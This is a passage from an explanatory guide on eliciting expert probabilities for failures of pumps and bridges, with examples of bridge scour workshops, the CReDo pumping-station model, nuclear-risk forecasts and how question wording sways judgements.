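If an analyst asks for the probability that "the bridge" will fail without saying which bridge, the expert may answer for one she once inspected. Even if she doesn't, he can't tell from her single number how unsure she is about the proportion of bridges that will fail. If he treats that number as a known rate, he will underestimate the chance that many of the client's bridges fail in the same flood, as in the example of the ten pumps and five spares.

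For the named pumping station, asking about the proportion is risky because the expert will answer for stations of that kind and leave out what she knows about this one, which may be why the client hired her. An engineer who gives this pump three times the usual odds would still answer 0.3 for the group, even though her probability for this pump is 0.48. If a standby pump costs £40,000 to hire and the potential loss is £100,000, a client who relies on the 0.3 will not hire one and will face an expected loss of £48,000.

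A more serious example is Åknes, a mountainside in Norway where a rock slide of up to 100 million cubic metres threatens Geiranger, one of the country's most visited tourist sites. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* compares the usual analysis of Åknes, which interprets probability as a frequency, with an alternative, and concludes that the frequency interpretation is a fallacy where data are limited. Even if that goes too far, the frequency interpretation is difficult to apply here because slides on other mountains are evidence about a slide at Åknes but not repetitions of it.

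An expert who is asked about the event can still use evidence about similar events, which O'Hagan and colleagues call "quasi-repetition". In their example, a medical expert might know that the makers of six out of seven asthma drugs claim at least a certain improvement in breathing. She doesn't give the next drug a probability of 6/7, because the drugs all differ, but she can start there and consider how typical the new one is. If the client of the named pumping station also needs the proportion, the analyst can ask the engineer for it first, and then ask what probability she would give for this pump if the proportion theta were 10% or 60%.

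The wanted man either is in the house or is not. Fox and Ulkumen trace this kind of uncertainty back to the French mathematician Pascal, who treated belief in God as a bet on whether God exists. It makes no sense to ask in what share of universes God exists. But a question about a proportion can still work when the fact is already settled. It meets every condition for a coin under a hand, or for a pump picked at random from a warehouse where some pumps have bad seals. It doesn't work for the house, because nobody picked the house at random. If intelligence officers were asked about "houses like this", they would have to estimate how often leads of similar quality turn out to be right. That estimate would be useful, but it would leave out most of what they have learned about this house. A planner who thinks of the man's presence as a matter of chance may also forget that they could pay for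 more information about the house.

For the new design, experts who have to give a proportion will each make up a population. One might think of all pumping stations, another of all floating structures, and a third of new designs in their first year. The analyst can fit a beta distribution to each expert's answers, but its width will partly reflect the population that expert chose, and the width determines how far the first real flood will move the client's estimate. If the analyst fits Beta(3,7), the expert's opinion gets the same weight as ten observed floods, although no station of this design has been through a flood.

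Dividing the event into parts may help. Suppose the new station floats, and works in a flood only if its motor keeps running and its mooring holds. The motor is a standard model with a long record, so the analyst can ask about the proportion that fail, and the mean of the expert's distribution might be 0.1. The mooring is new, so he asks for the probability that it will break in this flood if the motor keeps running, and she says 0.2. The probability that the station will fail is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. He should include the condition about the motor when he asks about the mooring, because a flood violent enough to stop the motor may well break the mooring too.

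## Asking experts about a proportion

Once an analyst and an engineer have agreed on a suitable population, such as the 400 pumps of one model now in service, each standing in two metres of water for twelve hours, the analyst can ask the engineer what share of them would fail. They also have to agree on what counts as a failure. The owner of a basement archive would say that a pump has failed if it cuts out and restarts an hour later, but a farmer draining a field might not mind. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025), a review of elicitation methods for quality control, gives a model question about the share of faulty items from a production process. The question specifies the product, the manufacturer, the new factory and the year, so experts don't have to guess the conditions.

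### From quantiles to a probability for this pump

The analyst next asks for low, middle and high quantiles of theta. He should ask about the extremes before the middle, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The order of the remaining questions varies. Hicks and colleagues describe SHELF as going from the widest feasible range to the quartiles and then the median, while the animal-welfare experts in *Welfare of broilers on farm* gave limits, then a median, then quartiles. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a suggestion that people who must give a whole interval at once think of only a narrow set of possibilities, but it describes the evidence on such points as mostly anecdotal.

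Suppose the engineer gives 0.10, 0.28 and 0.55 as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A beta distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't usually match three quantiles exactly, and the analyst uses software to find the closest fit. Beta(3,7) has quantiles of 0.098, 0.286 and 0.550, which are close enough to hers.

He can use the spare quantile to check the fit. If she had said 0.08, 0.12 and 0.65, no beta distribution would fit closely, and he should ask her why. She may have two situations in mind, such as one where the manufacturer fixed a seal fault and one where it didn't. The extension method in SHELF can then combine her separate judgements about each into a distribution with more than one peak.

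He then tells her some implications of the fitted curve that she didn't state herself. Beta(3,7) gives a 50% chance that theta lies between 0.20 and 0.39, and a 9% chance that more than half the pumps would fail. It also implies that if ten of these pumps survived such a flood, she would halve her probability that the next one fails, from 0.30 to 0.15. She might accept the first two statements but reject the last, because ten pumps wouldn't change her probability that much. In that case her quantiles are too far apart to match her beliefs, and she should revise them before he continues.

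The mean of Beta(3,7) is 3/10, so her event probability is 0.3 for any pump on the list that she has no reason to single out.

Finally, he asks whether she knows anything about the actual pump that the description leaves out. Say she has seen a crack in its casing and thinks this triples the odds of failure, whatever theta is. As in the seal example, she should adjust each possible value of theta before averaging, which gives about 0.53. Tripling the odds of the mean is quicker but gives 0.56, which is slightly too high. He should also check that she didn't have the cracked pump in mind when she gave her quantiles, because that would count the crack twice.

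### Why the median is the wrong number to take

The most common error in this procedure is to use the median, rather than the mean, as the event probability. The median is an easy choice because the expert gave it directly and it looks like her best estimate. This does little harm for the pumps, where the median is 0.286 and the mean is 0.3, but it can do a lot of harm for rare events.

Imagine an expert on bridges who gives 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the share of a certain type that would fail in a moderate flood. Each figure is ten times the one before, which suggests a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of theta follows a normal curve. The 95% point of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

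σ = ln(0.1/0.01) / 1.645 = 1.40

and the mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2):

E[theta] = 0.01 × exp(1.40²/2) = 0.01 × 2.66 = 0.027

Her event probability is therefore nearly three times her median. An owner with 1,000 such bridges, all facing a flood of this kind, should expect 27 failures, whereas multiplying the median by 1,000 gives only 10. Spending £2,000 on a bridge to prevent a £100,000 loss is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.02, so an owner who used the median would wrongly decide against the work.

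The gap arises because theta could be much further above 0.01 than below it. The gap grows quickly with the expert's uncertainty. With a lognormal fit, if the 95% quantile is three times the median, the mean is 1.25 times the median, and if the quantile is thirty times the median, the mean is 8.5 times the median.

Asking for a "best guess" makes the problem worse because the phrase is ambiguous. Hicks and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol, another set procedure for questioning experts, in which each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and her confidence in the interval. The bridge expert could defend as her best guess the most likely value of theta, at the peak of her lognormal curve (0.0014), the median (0.01) or the mean (0.027).

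When an event has more than two possible outcomes, the medians of their proportions may not add up to 1. *Dirichlet elicitation*, a guide to judging several proportions together, gives an example in which patients have a good outcome, have lasting effects or die. The fitted medians are 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15, which add up to 0.99. The means add up to exactly 1, as the probabilities of the three outcomes for any one patient must.

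### How much depends on the upper tail

The figure of 0.027 depends heavily on the lognormal curve. The expert gave a 5% chance that theta exceeds 0.1, but did not say by how much. In the lognormal fit, values above 0.1 contribute 40% of the mean. The rest of the curve contributes about 0.016, so the event probability is about 0.016 plus 0.05 times the average value of theta when it exceeds 0.1.

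| If theta exceeds 0.1, it | Average above 0.1 | Event probability |
|---|---|---|
| is only just above 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| follows the lognormal curve | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| is 1, so every bridge fails | 1.00 | 0.066 |

If the analyst doesn't assume a curve for the lower values either, her three quantiles are compatible with any mean from about 0.01 to 0.1.

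When the user sets limits of 0 and 1, the SHELF software fits several distributions to the same quantiles, including a lognormal, a gamma and a beta, so the user still has to choose one. The lognormal gives theta a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding 1, which is impossible, but truncating it at 1 lowers the mean only to 0.026. A beta distribution that matches the expert's median and 95% quantile has a mean of about 0.025, but its 5% quantile is about 0.00004, where she said 0.001. This poor fit at the low end hardly affects the mean. SHELF also fits a log Student-t distribution, whose upper tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean unless it is truncated at 1.

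The analyst can also ask, "If the share did turn out to be above 0.1, what would you expect it to be?" If the expert says 0.15, because the only bridges at serious risk are the few on gravel beds, her event probability is about 0.023. If she has no idea, he should recalculate the probability with several different tails and see whether the client's decision changes.

He has a further reason to use means when there are several experts. Their distributions are often combined in a linear pool, which *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines as a weighted average of the experts' probability curves. The mean of the pool is the weighted average of the experts' own means, but medians don't combine in this way. With equal weights, event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 therefore combine to give 0.03.

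### Nineteen experts on bridge scour

Fast water can wash away the riverbed around a bridge's foundations, which engineers call scour. *Vulnerability of bridges to scour* (Lamb, Aspinall and colleagues, 2017) reports on a 2015 workshop in London at which 19 experts estimated how often scour makes bridges fail. Twelve came from UK organisations, five from the United States, and one each from Canada and New Zealand. The organisers wanted figures for models of whole road and rail networks, where nobody has time to study each bridge, so a question about a type of bridge suited their purpose.

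They used Cooke's classical model to combine the answers, which gives more weight to experts who have judged their own uncertainty well. Each expert first gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for some "seed" quantities whose values only the organisers know. An expert scores well if the true values fall within her ranges about as often as her quantiles imply, and her ranges are narrow. The method suits proportions because past proportions are often on record. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe a study of future antibiotic resistance whose ten seed questions asked about the same resistance rates in earlier periods.

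For each kind of bridge and flood, the London experts gave three quantiles for the range in which the "true" failure probability lay. They first had to agree on the kinds, which led to a long debate, mainly between the British and the North Americans. They settled on typical UK conditions, which excluded alpine, desert and continental-scale rivers. Watercourses were either managed to reduce scour or not. Shallow foundations formed one class, and foundations that were deep or on bedrock formed another. Maintenance was "none", "routine" (roughly today's good practice) or "premium". Failure included actual or eventual collapse, as well as any damage, probably from scour, that endangered safety, interrupted service and needed repair.

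The table gives the pooled results that Lamb and colleagues report in words. A 25-year flood is one so large that a river has a 1 in 25 chance of reaching it in any year.

| Flood and bridge | Central estimate of failure probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year flood, any of the types | About 1% or less | About 0.01% to a few per cent |
| 500-year flood, good maintenance, stable channel, deep or bedrock foundations | Under 20% | Possibly under 1% or nearly 95% |
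| 500-year flood, poor maintenance, or weak foundations in an unstable channel | Nearer 50% | Possibly under 1% or nearly 95% |
| 1,000-year flood after an earlier 100-year flood with no maintenance in between, generic bridge | Over 50% | From about 1%, with no useful upper limit |

As one would expect, the estimates rose with the size of the flood and fell with better maintenance. But the differences between scenarios were generally much smaller than the ranges around each estimate. Weighting the experts by performance narrowed many of the ranges, especially for the sturdiest bridges, and greatly lowered the upper limit for 100-year floods, but it made little difference for 500-year floods. Almost nobody has seen floods that large, so perhaps the experts who had judged the seed quantities well knew no more about them than the others did.

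The study's central estimates are medians, so they should not be used as event probabilities, which are means. An expert with quantiles of 1%, 20% and 95% could have a mean anywhere from about 14% to 57%, depending on how she spreads her belief between them. The workshop also asked how large a flood should trigger an inspection, and for that question the published results include both the median and the mean. With performance weighting, the median was a 5.6-year flood and the mean was a 15-year flood. With equal weights, they were 26 and 94 years.

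### What the wide ranges contain

Part of the width comes from not knowing the proportion. Severe floods are rare, and no one has observed a thousand bridges in a 500-year flood and counted how many failed.

Another part may come from real differences between the bridges in a class. The "deep/bedrock" class, for example, included both modern bridges on deep piles and old ones built directly on rock. For the questions about successive floods, the organisers told the experts to treat variation in foundations, rivers and maintenance as part of their uncertainty about a "generic bridge". An expert who follows that instruction gives a wide range even if she knows the overall proportion exactly.

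Suppose an expert knows that half the bridges in a class have a 2% chance of failing and the other half have a 60% chance. She has almost no uncertainty about the share that would fail, which is 31%. A second expert knows only that all the bridges have the same chance of failing, and thinks that chance is equally likely to be 2% or 60%. Both experts might give a range from 2% to 60%, and both would give a 31% probability that a bridge picked at random fails. But the owner of 100 of these bridges should expect about 31 failures if the first expert is right, and either about 2 or about 60 if the second is. Confusing variation between bridges with ignorance about them doesn't change the mean, but it makes the range useless for planning how many repair crews to keep.

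It does more damage when experts interpret the question differently, because this can distort the mean too. Some of the London experts said afterwards that they had wanted more context. An expert who assumed that engineers inspect every bridge after a flood would worry less about a second flood than one who didn't. The questions didn't specify whether the riverbed was cohesive, like clay, or loose, like sand, or whether the river was tidal. In an earlier part of the workshop, some experts had thought a question about climate change was about the next few years, while others had thought it was about the long term. If two experts have different kinds of bridge in mind, the average of their answers may not describe either kind.

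Lamb and colleagues attribute the large uncertainties both to differences in interpretation and to differences in how the experts judge uncertainty. Neither they nor anyone else can work out how much each contributed, because each expert gave only three numbers per scenario. They recommend consulting the experts before such a workshop to find out whether the questions are precise enough. Dropping the phrase "true failure probability" would also help, because the phrase leaves open whether the expert should think of one bridge or of the whole class. An organiser could instead ask "If 1,000 bridges of this type each faced such a flood, how many would fail?", which has only one meaning, and then ask separately how much the risk varies from bridge to bridge.

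The overlapping ranges also make maintenance look less important than it may be. The experts stressed inspection and maintenance throughout the workshop, yet the assumed level of maintenance changed their estimates only slightly compared with the width of the ranges. Lamb and colleagues describe this as a tension, but it need not be one, because an expert might be sure that premium maintenance halves the number of failures without knowing what that number is. Her ranges might then be 0.1% to 10% without premium maintenance and 0.05% to 5% with it, which overlap almost completely. To learn that she expects maintenance to halve failures, an analyst has to ask about both cases together, for example, "If 10% failed without maintenance, how many would fail with it?"

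### Averages and individual patients

Health agencies face the same problem when they decide whether to pay for a treatment before anyone knows its long-term effects. Their models usually need an average over all patients, such as the share who recover or the mean length of a hospital stay, and the uncertainty about that average. But doctors mostly remember individual patients. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* warns that experts drawing on their own experience may report how much outcomes vary between patients instead of how uncertain they are about the average.

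Suppose most patients stay in hospital for between 1 and 30 days, and a doctor is confident that the average is between 6 and 8. If an analyst asks for "the lowest and highest plausible length of stay", the doctor may well say 1 and 30, and the analyst's model will then treat an average of 30 days as plausible. *Preparing early economic evaluations* describes a study that avoided this by asking for the average length of stay and then for the lowest and highest values the average might have, so as to capture only epistemic uncertainty.

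With a yes/no outcome, a doctor can't make quite the same mistake, because each patient either recovers or doesn't. She may instead report how recovery rates differ between hospitals. If she has seen rates from 40% to 90%, she might give those as her limits for the national rate, even if she knows that rate to within a few points. The reference case also notes that experts may draw on patient populations that really differ. It recommends that the pooled distribution reflect these differences and that analysts find out why they exist. That is sensible if nobody knows which population the new patients will resemble. But if the agency has already specified the patients, a doctor whose patients are much sicker should adjust her figures before analysts pool them.

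Some decisions need both the average and the variation. In *Pain score distribution*, experts compared two operations for a broken elbow, one replacing the whole joint and the other only the end of the upper arm bone, to see whether a trial was worth running. They judged the median pain score a year after surgery and, separately, the standard deviation among patients. They agreed on medians of 14 out of 50 for the full replacement and 17 for the partial one, with standard deviations of 9 and 12. The differences among patients were therefore much larger than the difference between the medians, and the study concluded that a trial was unlikely to show a benefit of either operation if pain was the main outcome. The planners needed the spread among patients for that calculation, so they could not have used a range that mixed it with the experts' doubts about the medians.

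Long-term survival is also a proportion, such as the share of patients still alive after ten years. Guidance by Oakley and colleagues, funded by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends asking clinicians for a probability distribution and not just a best estimate or their approval of a curve someone else has drawn. A clinician who puts the ten-year share between 0.2 and 0.4 is expressing uncertainty about the whole group, since any one patient will be either alive or dead. So far, few companies have followed the advice. In *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals*, Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues reviewed the appraisals that NICE published from March 2025, when the guidance came out, to May 2026. Long-term survival was a main point of committee discussion in 47 of them. Companies had used structured elicitation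 in four of these, and the committee counted its absence as a weakness in two others.

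## Asking experts directly about the event

If an analyst can't find a suitable population, or the expert doesn't consider this pump interchangeable with others in the group, the analyst should ask her for the probability of this one failure. The Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo), a British project, asked this kind of question about a wastewater pumping station exposed to coastal flooding. CReDo is a "digital twin", a computer model that draws on data from real equipment, and it combines flood simulations with data on the networks of UK Power Networks, Anglian Water and BT. Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo report 3* describes asking owners how likely each of their assets was to fail in a particular future flood. Other researchers could then calculate the knock-on effects, such as telephone lines going dead after a power failure.

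A general failure rate would have left out much of what the owners knew. Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo Technical Report 3* lists causes of failure that differ between stations, including how high the main parts stand, whether they can work under water, and whether a repair crew can still get there by road.

### Wording the event

Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, suggest testing a question by imagining that you put it to a clairvoyant. The question is well defined if she could answer it without asking you to clarify anything. "Will the pump fail in the flood?" is not well defined, because she would need to ask which flood you mean, how long the pump has to stop for, and whether a power cut counts as a failure.

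The analyst might instead write: "Suppose that sea water stands one metre deep at this station for six hours on a day in January 2030, and that the mains supply stays on. Will pump 2 stop for more than an hour during that time?" This follows the advice in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* to specify the place and time, use the experts' own vocabulary and ask about something observable in principle. The condition about the mains excludes power cuts, so if the client wants them included, the analyst should say so in the question.

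If the flood never comes, nobody will learn whether the pump would have stopped. The question is still clear, because it defines what would count as a failure if the flood came. Any bet on it is called off if there is no flood.

### Arriving at one number

The expert should know how the client will use her answer. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that some experts will make judgements for academic purposes but not for regulation or a court case. It also recommends practice questions, because most experts have never had to express their beliefs as probabilities. After practising, the expert should review the evidence. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires this review for yes/no questions as well as for quantities.

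The analyst can find the expert's probability with a probability wheel, a two-coloured disc with a spinner. As *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes, he offers her either a prize if the spinner stops on grey or the same prize if the event happens. As with the urn of marbles, he adjusts the grey area until she has no preference. Suppose the event is a pump failure. With half the wheel grey, she chooses the wheel, so her probability of failure is below 0.5. She then chooses the pump at 20% grey, the wheel at 35% and the pump at 28%. At 30% she can't decide, so after five questions he has her probability, 0.3. He should alternate between high and low settings, because if he moves gradually from one end she may stop too soon.

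He can also vary the stakes. In the first of two bets, she wins £A if the pump fails and loses £B if it doesn't. The second bet has the signs reversed, so she wins £B if the pump survives and loses £A if it fails. If her probability of failure is p, the bets are worth

Ap − B(1−p) and B(1−p) − Ap

on average. They are equally good when Ap = B(1−p), which gives p = B/(A+B). If she has no preference when A is £70 and B is £30, her probability is 0.3. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* warns that a long series of bets tires experts, and mentions using bets to check answers that the expert has given directly. That seems the best use of them here. The analyst can ask for the probability outright, offer two or three choices near her answer, and then ask for the probability that the pump survives, to see whether the two add up to 1.

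Decision analysts also use bets to define "exchangeable events", but in a different sense from de Finetti's. In *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Theory*, Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021) call two events that can't both happen exchangeable if a person doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them, whatever the prizes for other events. She must then consider the two events equally likely. For example, if she is equally willing to bet that the flood will stay below 1.4 metres or that it will rise above that level, each event has a probability of one half. In de Finetti's sense, the failures of two pumps can be exchangeable even though both may happen and each has a probability of only 0.3.

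A dislike of betting on floods makes probabilities from the wheel look too low. The method instead compares two bets on the same flood, so the dislike affects both equally. Baillon (2008) tested the method in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* and found that it avoided this problem, but that the resulting probabilities might not add up as they should.

Whichever method he uses, the analyst should write down the expert's reasons as well as her number. If she says 0.3 because she expects water to reach the control panel, a survey showing that the panel stands above two metres would change her answer. In the Delphi method, the organisers also show each expert the others' numbers and reasons, without names, and ask again, usually for two or three rounds in total.

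### Splitting the event into steps

An expert may find the whole event hard to judge but know a lot about the steps that lead to it. The CReDo team used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects that give the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The number of questions grows quickly with the number of causes. If a pump's failure depends on whether the panel is under water, whether the power is off and whether a crew can reach the site, the expert must give eight conditional probabilities of failure, plus the probabilities of the causes.

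In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts took about two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks, to give the probabilities for part of a model concerning the oesophagus. The researchers advised them to start with the outcomes whose probabilities were easiest to judge and then divide the remaining probability among the others, which worked very well. The researchers also labelled the numbers on the answer scale with words, but the experts tended to read "improbable", which was meant to stand for about 15%, as 5% or less.

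Splitting an event can also show where people disagree. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting team Samotsvety estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear attack from staying in London another month. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, thought the forecast far too low and replied with his own figures.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
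|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London is hit, if they do | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident fails to escape, if London is hit | 25% | 70% |
| A person in central London dies, if a bomb reaches it | 78% | 78% |
| Death within the month from staying in London | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's final figure is about 15 times Samotsvety's. Most of the difference comes from the chances that a nuclear war would reach London and that residents would fail to get out first, and little comes from the chance of a nuclear war starting.

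Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding, because the questions left two points unclear that a clairvoyant would have had to ask about. Scoblic had pictured residents trying to leave after nuclear weapons had already fallen on Europe, while the forecasters had in mind people who would leave at earlier warning signs. He had also read the last question as being about a single "tactical" weapon, which he thought would kill about 8% of people in central London. When the forecasters explained that they had included larger attacks, he accepted their 78%.

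Scoblic got his figure for the first row by splitting it into two further estimates. He gave a 5% chance that Russia and NATO would fight a conventional war that killed at least 100 troops within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying these gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. He preferred to start with conventional war because the two sides have had many confrontations that did not spread.

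The steps have to cover every way the event could happen. Scoblic thought that conventional fighting would come before a nuclear exchange in 95% of cases, so his calculation left out the other 5%. Including those cases would raise his estimate only from 1.25% to about 1.3%. But a commenter on the discussion was more worried about false alarms in early warning systems, which could start a nuclear war without any fighting beforehand. If the commenter is right, Scoblic's two steps leave out much of the danger.

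### Starting from a base rate

Scoblic also discussed how likely a nuclear war between the United States and Russia had been before the invasion. He wrote that even rough comparison classes were hard to form, because nobody has ever fought such a war. Yet in the same paragraph, "for the sake of argument", he raised a published estimate of 0.38% a year to 0.65%, because he thought relations between the two countries had become less stable.

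These two positions are compatible. A starting figure can be useful even if the event doesn't belong to any class with a known frequency, as long as the expert knows where the figure came from and has reasons for moving away from it. Scoblic had a reason for going above 0.38%, but he later admitted that he hadn't examined that figure in detail.

Luisa Rodriguez calculated the annual probability of nuclear war for Rethink Priorities (2019) as the simple average of three estimates. A model based on past near misses gave 0.9%, a survey of security experts gave 0.24%, and a group of forecasters with good records gave 0.01%. None of these estimates was a count of past wars. The only count she considered was one wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year, and she gave it little weight because no other country could have retaliated in 1945.

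Samotsvety's forecasters objected to the simple average and preferred the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product), which gives 0.13%. If Scoblic had started there and raised it by the same factor, he would have reached 0.22%. However, the 0.9% was a median, and a commenter who fitted a curve to the model's range got a mean of about 1.7%. Using that mean in the simple average gives 0.65%, the same as Scoblic's figure. The choice of average therefore changed the starting point by a larger factor than Scoblic's judgement about arms control changed the estimate.

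An expert can guard against this by starting from two different classes. Suppose 6 of 40 pumping stations on record failed in floods like this one, which is odds of 3 to 17. This station's control panel is unusually low, which the engineer thinks triples the odds, but its doors seal well, which she thinks halves them. She gets odds of 4.5 to 17, a probability of 0.21. She then starts again from the eight stations with low panels, three of which failed, which is odds of 3 to 5. Halving these for the doors gives 3 to 10, a probability of 0.23. The two answers are close enough for her to say "a bit over 0.2". If they had been 0.1 and 0.5, she would know she had misjudged one of the adjustments or left something out.

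The analyst should have the expert decide what makes this station different before she decides how far to move from 15%. Once someone has mentioned that figure, it can anchor her answer too closely. Stael von Holstein and Matheson have the interviewer deal with anchors, and with the balance between general and specific information, before the expert gives any probabilities.

### Events without precedent

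Some people think that experts should not give probabilities for such events. Scoblic wrote that nuclear war comes close to "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty from risks that past statistics can measure. John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in 1937, in a passage that *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* quotes. He contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. About the war and the copper price, he wrote, "We simply do not know."

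Some people conclude that if an event has no precedent, its probability must be 50/50. In *Wiblin, Probability, and Nuclear War*, Wiblin responds by asking for the probability of a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, in the 100 years after that, and in the whole 200 years. Anyone who thinks that all unprecedented events are 50/50 has to answer 50% each time, which Wiblin says is a contradiction.

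Strictly speaking, the three answers would be consistent for somebody who was certain that either both centuries would have a war or neither would, much as all the pumps with the same control box fail together. Hardly anybody believes that about nuclear war, but we can avoid this exception by asking whether the next total nuclear war will come in the first century, in the second, or in neither. Exactly one of these must be true, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%, and three answers of 50% add up to 150%.

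This argument refutes the 50/50 rule, but it doesn't show that Keynes was wrong. He gave no number, and someone who declines to answer any of the questions hasn't contradicted himself. The argument also doesn't determine which number to give. It is consistent to say 1% for each century and about 2% for the two combined, or 60% for each and 84% for the two combined.

*Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* has a better reply to people who refuse to give a number. Like the wheel, it defines a probability by a choice, but the prize doesn't have to be money, which would be of little use after a nuclear war. Its example is a button that gives humanity a known chance of surviving for millions of years and otherwise guarantees that it won't. If you would press it when the chance is 99.999% but not when it is 0.001%, your own probability for humanity's survival lies somewhere between.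 According to the essay, your answer might still swing between 10% and 90%, depending on your mood and on how somebody asks. Your choices show that you have some belief about the matter, but a range that wide may not be much use to a client.

People who reject probabilities still have to act. A Londoner in March 2022 had to choose whether to stay or leave, and could have used another rule, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. Under that rule, she would have left whether the monthly risk was 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 3 billion, which few people would accept.

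Even experts who agree to give a number need a reason for it beyond how many possibilities they list, because there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Scoblic first thought 50/50 was a reasonable probability that a nuclear exchange would reach London, then settled on 65%. The forecasters replied that there were four possibilities: a one-off accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe, or escalation to places like London. Someone with no idea which would happen should give each 25%. Scoblic and his editor, Josh Rosenberg, pointed out that one could just as well split the war confined to Ukraine into wars confined to a single battlefield, a single region or the whole country. With six possibilities, London's share falls to 17%.

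### Ten experts and one pump

Wilson and colleagues based an example of combining event probabilities on a CReDo workshop. The numbers are synthetic, so they show how the method works but aren't evidence about a real pump. Ten experts give their probabilities that a pump will fail in a flash flood, and the analysts sort them into two groups by their reasons:

- Group 1: 0.44, 0.49, 0.48, 0.39, 0.33, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.41, with an average of 0.41
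- Group 2: 0.09 and 0.11, with an average of 0.10

The average of all ten is 0.35. Wilson and colleagues instead use a hierarchical model, which gives 0.30. The model treats the experts' answers as data from which a decision maker, such as the pump's owner, can learn:

1. The owner starts with a distribution for p, the value around which expert opinion centres. In the main example it is flat, so she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible.
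2. Each group has its own centre, which comes from a beta distribution with mean p. Its parameters are n_B × p and n_B × (1−p), where a larger n_B keeps the groups closer together.
3. Each expert's answer comes from a beta distribution whose mean is the centre of her group. A second number, n_W, controls how closely the members of a group agree.
4. The owner doesn't know n_B or n_W, so she gives each a distribution with a mean of 10. If n_W is 10 and a group's centre is 0.4, its members' answers have a standard deviation of about 0.15.
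5. A computer uses Bayes' theorem to work back from the ten answers to p. It draws a large number of plausible values of p, and their mean, 0.30, is the owner's event probability.

Grouping lowers the result because experts with the same reasons tend to be wrong in the same direction. If all eight experts in group 1 rely on a mistaken report that water will reach the control panel, all eight answers will be too high. The eighth answer therefore adds much less information than the first. Group 1 has 80% of the weight in the simple average, whereas a result of 0.30 corresponds to giving it about 64%.

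Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the result further, to 0.26. The model's result stays above that, largely because group 2 has only two members. Under the model, answers within a group scatter enough that two answers near 0.10 could easily come from a group whose centre is 0.15 or 0.2.

Whether 0.30 is better than 0.35 depends on how the experts arrived at their reasons. If the eight inspected the pump separately and all noticed the same weakness, their agreement deserves more weight than the model gives it. The result also depends on how the analyst groups the experts. If he had put the two low answers in separate groups, they would have counted for more. The owner's starting distribution can also affect the result. Wilson and colleagues tried starting means from 0.05 to 0.5 and found that the result stayed near the starting mean when n_B and n_W were small, but hardly depended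 on it when they were large.

They tested their related model for quantities on 45 past studies and concluded that it almost certainly does better on average than equal weighting, and probably better than Cooke's classical method. They report no such test of the model for events.

Hiring a £40,000 standby pump to prevent a £100,000 loss is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 0.4, so the choice between 0.30 and 0.35 makes no difference to the owner's decision. But group 1's average of 0.41 is just high enough to justify the hire, while group 2's 0.10 is far too low. She would gain more from finding out which group's reasons are right than from a better way of averaging the estimates.

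Wilson and colleagues assume that the experts' answers centre on "the true probability", which is hard to make sense of for a single failure. When they discuss quantities, they say that they are trying to learn about a distribution that represents the population of experts, and that interpretation makes more sense here too. The spread of the model's distribution for p then describes how unsure the owner is about where expert opinion centres, not how often pumps fail. She could narrow it by consulting fifty more experts with varied views, even if none of them had ever seen a pump in a flood.

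An analyst therefore can't use this distribution in place of one for theta. Its variance doesn't give the extra chance that two pumps will fail together. If ten similar pumps upstream survive the flood, the analyst can't update the distribution by adding ten to b, because it describes experts' opinions rather than the pumps themselves. He would have to go back to the experts and ask how the survivals change their probabilities for this pump.

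## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The engineer's probability for this pump should equal the mean of her distribution for theta, provided she considers the pumps on the list interchangeable. In practice, people don't always give two numbers that match. In experiments, small changes in a question's wording have changed the probability people give for the same event.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 fans of American professional basketball how likely the Chicago Bulls were to beat the Detroit Pistons on March 21st. They mentioned only that game to 34 of the fans, but first told the other 41 that the teams would play on three dates. Knowing about the other two games hardly helps predict this one, so the two groups' answers should have been about the same, but they differed. The results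 were similar for two other pairs of teams.

| Game | First team's chance, one game mentioned | First team's chance, three games mentioned | Average distance from 50%, one game | Average distance from 50%, three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulls v. Pistons | 72% | 63% | 21 points | 14 points |
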